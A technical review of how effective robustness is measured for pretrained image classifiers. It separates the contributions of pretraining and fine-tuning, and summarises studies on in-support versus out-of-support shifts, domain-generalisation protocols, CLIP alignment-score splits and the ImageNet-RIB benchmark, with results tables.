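Researchers usually fit the baseline function to models trained from random initial weights on the fine-tuning data alone. If a new fine-tuning method starts from pretrained weights, its effective robustness, which is its distance above that baseline, includes any gain from pretraining. Suppose the baseline predicts 40% accuracy on a shifted test set for a model with 80% reference accuracy. At the same reference accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained model reaches 52% and the new method reaches 54%. The new method then has an effective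 robustness of 14 points, although ordinary fine-tuning would have produced 12 of them.

Let β_scratch be the baseline for models trained from scratch, and β_fine a baseline for models that go through ordinary fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights. For a model f with reference accuracy x,

OOD accuracy of f − β_scratch(x) = [OOD accuracy of f − β_fine(x)] + [β_fine(x) − β_scratch(x)].

The first bracket is the contribution of the fine-tuning method (2 points in the example), and the second is the contribution of pretraining at equal reference accuracy (12 points).

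### How much of the gain survives fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on larger datasets have effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lose it by convergence. A single effective robustness value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when fine-tuning stopped.

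Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, measured how much effective robustness pretrained models have after fine-tuning. They fitted a line on the probit scale to the accuracies of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, and compared it with 55 models pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, no pretrained model was more than 1.80 points above the line, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some pretrained models were far above the line.

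All of these models had trained on ImageNet, so a mismatched reference set is unlikely to explain their gains on sketches. Seeing sketches during pretraining is a better explanation. The models showed almost no gain on ImageNet-V2, as we would expect if the zero-shot models' advantage there came from the reference set, although fine-tuning could also have removed a real advantage.

### Which shifts pretraining can help with

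Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model, a linear classifier with two classes trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, so training can change the weights only in directions in which those inputs vary. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, the result is

final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights orthogonal to every training input),

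where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data.

Suppose two numbers describe each animal photograph, one for ear shape and one for the glow of the eyes at night. The second number is always zero in daytime training photographs, so training never changes the weight on it. A model trained from scratch keeps its random initial weight, while a pretrained model keeps the weight it learned in pretraining. The two models classify every daytime photograph identically and can differ only on nighttime ones.

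This separates shifts into two kinds. In an in-support shift, every test image could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution, but the proportions differ. For example, cats may be mostly indoors in the fine-tuning data and mostly outdoors in the test data. An out-of-support shift includes images that the fine-tuning distribution would not produce, such as night photographs after fine-tuning on daytime ones. In the simple model, pretraining can help only with out-of-support shifts.

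Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by altering ImageNet in four ways. The two in-support shifts were a colour tint that matched the class in half of the training images but was random in the test images, and a reversal of which classes were common and which were rare. The two out-of-support shifts were a tint that appeared only in the test images, and images turned upside down. Fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, one of them CLIP, had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and substantial robustness on the out-of-support ones. However, the baseline was narrow because it consisted of one network evaluated at different points in its training.

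The result for in-support shifts depends on thorough fine-tuning. With a low learning rate or few passes through the data, CLIP stayed well above the line even on the in-support tint, because fine-tuning had barely changed the robust pretrained model. But its accuracy on both test sets was generally lower, so few people would choose those settings.

For natural shifts, they trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those in a shifted set. They counted a shifted image as out-of-support if the classifier estimated that it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet's distribution as under the shifted one. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the 55 pretrained models had much more effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the rest. On ImageNet-V2, the models had very little on either group.

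"Out-of-support" here refers only to the fine-tuning data. LAION contains many sketches, so when a model pretrained on it improves on sketches, that is weak evidence that the model generalizes to unseen styles.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining more directly, using hair colour classification in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. In this dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The researchers measured robustness by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was barely above the line for models trained from scratch. CLIP fine-tuned on 64 pictures, 32 originals and a copy of each with the hair colour changed, was far above it. Both models started from the same weights, so the difference comes from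 the fine-tuning data.

### Starting from weights with less information about the test

The same problem arises in research on domain generalisation, which does not use effective robustness. Researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and report its raw accuracy on a withheld domain. Under the standard protocol, DomainBed, every method starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. If the withheld domain also consists of photographs, the starting weights already contain information about it.

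Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this leakage by comparing training of the final layer alone with training of the whole network. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes in four styles, final-layer training was more accurate (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, which has seven classes, the two were about equal when photographs were the withheld domain (97.7% against 97.4%), but final-layer training was far worse when sketches were withheld (45.9% against 77.1%). Where the test resembles ImageNet, the pretrained features evidently account for most of the accuracy.

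They propose that methods should start from random or self-supervised weights, and that researchers should test each trained model on several withheld domains, because it is harder to tune a model's settings to several test sets than to one. On three domains of the NICO++ dataset, choosing settings by test accuracy raised the average score by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 with three.

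Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. The table gives each method's rank, with its average accuracy in brackets. ERM is ordinary training on all the available domains together.

| Method | ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 (72.9%) | 1 (69.0%) | 1 (73.8%) |
| CORAL | 2 (70.9%) | 3 (67.8%) | 3 (71.9%) |
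| Fishr | 3 (70.2%) | 8 (65.4%) | 6 (71.8%) |
| SagNet | 4 (70.2%) | 9 (65.2%) | 9 (71.2%) |
| Mixup | 5 (69.6%) | 4 (66.3%) | 4 (71.9%) |
| ERM | 6 (69.6%) | 6 (65.7%) | 5 (71.8%) |
| RSC | 7 (69.0%) | 2 (67.9%) | 2 (72.0%) |
| GroupDRO | 8 (67.6%) | 10 (64.9%) | 8 (71.3%) |
| IRM | 9 (67.5%) | 7 (65.5%) | 7 (71.6%) |
| MMD | 10 (65.8%) | 5 (65.9%) | 10 (67.0%) |

RSC's change in rank is the most convincing. With the ResNet-50, it goes from 0.6 points below ordinary training to 2.2 points above it. Fishr drops five places, but it only goes from 0.6 points above ordinary training to 0.3 below. With the ViT-B/16, the methods ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of one another, so their order means little. SWAD, which averages a model's weights over part of its training, ranks first throughout.

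The rankings from self-supervised weights agree better with those from training from scratch (rank correlations of 0.576 and 0.600) than the rankings from weights trained on labels do (0.261). However, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.65 with ten methods. The new protocol also differs from the old one in training length and in how it searches for settings, so the starting weights may not explain every change in rank.

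### Splitting the test images by what pretraining already handles

The best domain-generalisation methods now start from CLIP, which the revised protocol excludes. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep CLIP and divide the test images instead. Before any fine-tuning, they give each image an alignment score, the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a caption naming its correct class. They label images scoring from 0.21 to 0.40 "in-pretraining" and those from 0.15 to 0.21 "out-of-pretraining". They discard images below 0.15, many of which are mislabelled, and images above 0.40, which often contain the class name as text.

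They applied this split to PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures. They used the same ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-400M, to compute the alignment scores and to initialize every method. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | All images | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, no fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
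| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MPA | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO and MPA combined | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its original weights and outputs, performs best on the full data. On the out-of-pretraining images, it no longer outperforms the older combination of MIRO and MPA. MPA, which averages weights during training, also overtakes MIRO on these images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalise.

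Their own figures support this only in part. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CLIPood gains 5.7 points on in-pretraining images and 9.0 on out-of-pretraining images, so fine-tuning does help where CLIP was weak. But on the out-of-pretraining images, CLIPood closes only about a third of the gap to a model trained on the test domain, compared with almost half on the in-pretraining images. The gains also vary by dataset. On out-of-pretraining images, accuracy rises from 48.1% to 63.9% on OfficeHome but only from 80.2% to 80.7% on VLCS.

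Some of the out-of-pretraining images are harder. Even the model trained on the test domain scores 15.2 points lower on them, which is over half of CLIPood's 27.6-point drop. Small objects may be one reason, since object size correlates with the alignment score on four of the five datasets.

The name "out-of-pretraining" can also be misleading, because zero-shot CLIP already classifies 81.4% of these images correctly on PACS. This can happen because the alignment score measures only how close an image is to its correct class, while a correct prediction requires every wrong class to be further away.

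### Fine-tuning on the shifted sets themselves

In the comparisons so far, the fine-tuning data contain all the classes in the test. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) drop this condition in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, consists of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They fine-tune a model on one of the eight, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each set.

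Their main measure is the average change in raw accuracy on the other sets. They also report a version of effective robustness. After fine-tuning on set i, it is the average over the other sets j of

accuracy on set j − β_j(accuracy on set i),

where β_j predicts accuracy on set j from accuracy on set i. They call the result an improvement, but the formula does not subtract the model's effective robustness before fine-tuning, so it measures a level and not a change.

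The table compares three ViT-B/16 models, all of which had also been trained on ImageNet before the experiment. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

| Pretraining data | Change in raw accuracy, full fine-tuning | Effective robustness, full fine-tuning | Effective robustness, WiSE-FT | Effective robustness, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.8 | −17.6 | −11.6 | −3.7 |
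| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | −5.6 | −18.5 | −11.6 | −5.4 |
| LAION-2B | −40.4 | −31.7 | −21.9 | −0.3 |

Every effective robustness value is negative, even for the ImageNet model, whose accuracy on the other sets rose. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to missing classes. ImageNet-R, for example, has only 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-Sketch. Suppose a model fine-tuned on ImageNet-R does so well there that the baseline predicts 70% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. If it reaches 70% on the 200 shared classes but only 30% on the other 800, its overall accuracy is 38% and its effective robustness is −32 points, even though its accuracy on the classes it was fine-tuned on matches the prediction.

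Missing classes are probably not the whole explanation, because five of the eight sets contain all 1,000 classes. A mismatched reference set could also produce negative values, though in the opposite direction from CLIP's. In describing the measure, Hwang and colleagues do not specify which models they used to fit the baseline. If those models had never trained on sketches, only a very good classifier among them would reach 60% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the baseline would predict high accuracy on photographs for any model with that score. But a model fine-tuned on sketches can reach 60% without getting any better at photographs.

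Both problems affect all three models, so they don't readily explain why the LAION-2B model does so much worse after full fine-tuning. That model has actually become less accurate. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's validation images, which cover every class, the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 68.8% to 36.3%, while the ImageNet model's rose from 38.0% to 40.9%.

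The LAION-2B model's higher starting accuracy cannot be the main reason it lost more, since the ImageNet-21K model started almost as high and lost far less. Among CLIP models of one architecture, the average loss grew from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION pairs to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. Small fine-tuning sets made the loss worse. Hwang and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, and freezing the layer that changed most did not prevent the collapse.

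The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points on average instead of 38.1. It still lost more than the models pretrained on ImageNet data, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets would be about 57%, well above the ImageNet model's starting accuracy of 43%.

With LoRA, the order reverses and the LAION-2B model is closest to zero. This is a weak success, because LoRA hardly learned the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the fine-tuning set stayed low, so the baseline predicted low accuracy on the other sets too.

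### What a shared starting point can isolate

When two methods start from the same pretrained weights, both share the contribution of pretraining, so the difference between their results comes from the methods. Two examples are CLIPood's 12.6-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning and the higher two-reference values of WiSE-FT compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP models.

A method can produce this difference by preserving the model's old skills as well as by teaching it new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by 6.0 points, so almost half of CLIPood's lead comes from avoiding that loss. The difference also holds only for the pretrained weights used in the comparison. Starting from self-supervised ResNet-50 weights, CORAL beats ordinary training by 2.1 points in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Starting from CLIP weights, it trails ordinary training by 0.5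 points in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, which uses a slightly different group of datasets.

Comparing models that share a starting point cannot show whether the pretrained model was already robust, because its robustness cancels out. Comparing against models trained from scratch includes that robustness but does not identify its source. A LAION model might recognise sketches because it trained on sketches or because it generalises well from photographs, and its distance above the line could be the same in both cases. Distinguishing the two explanations requires control over the pretraining data, as in the experiments that removed renditions from LAION.
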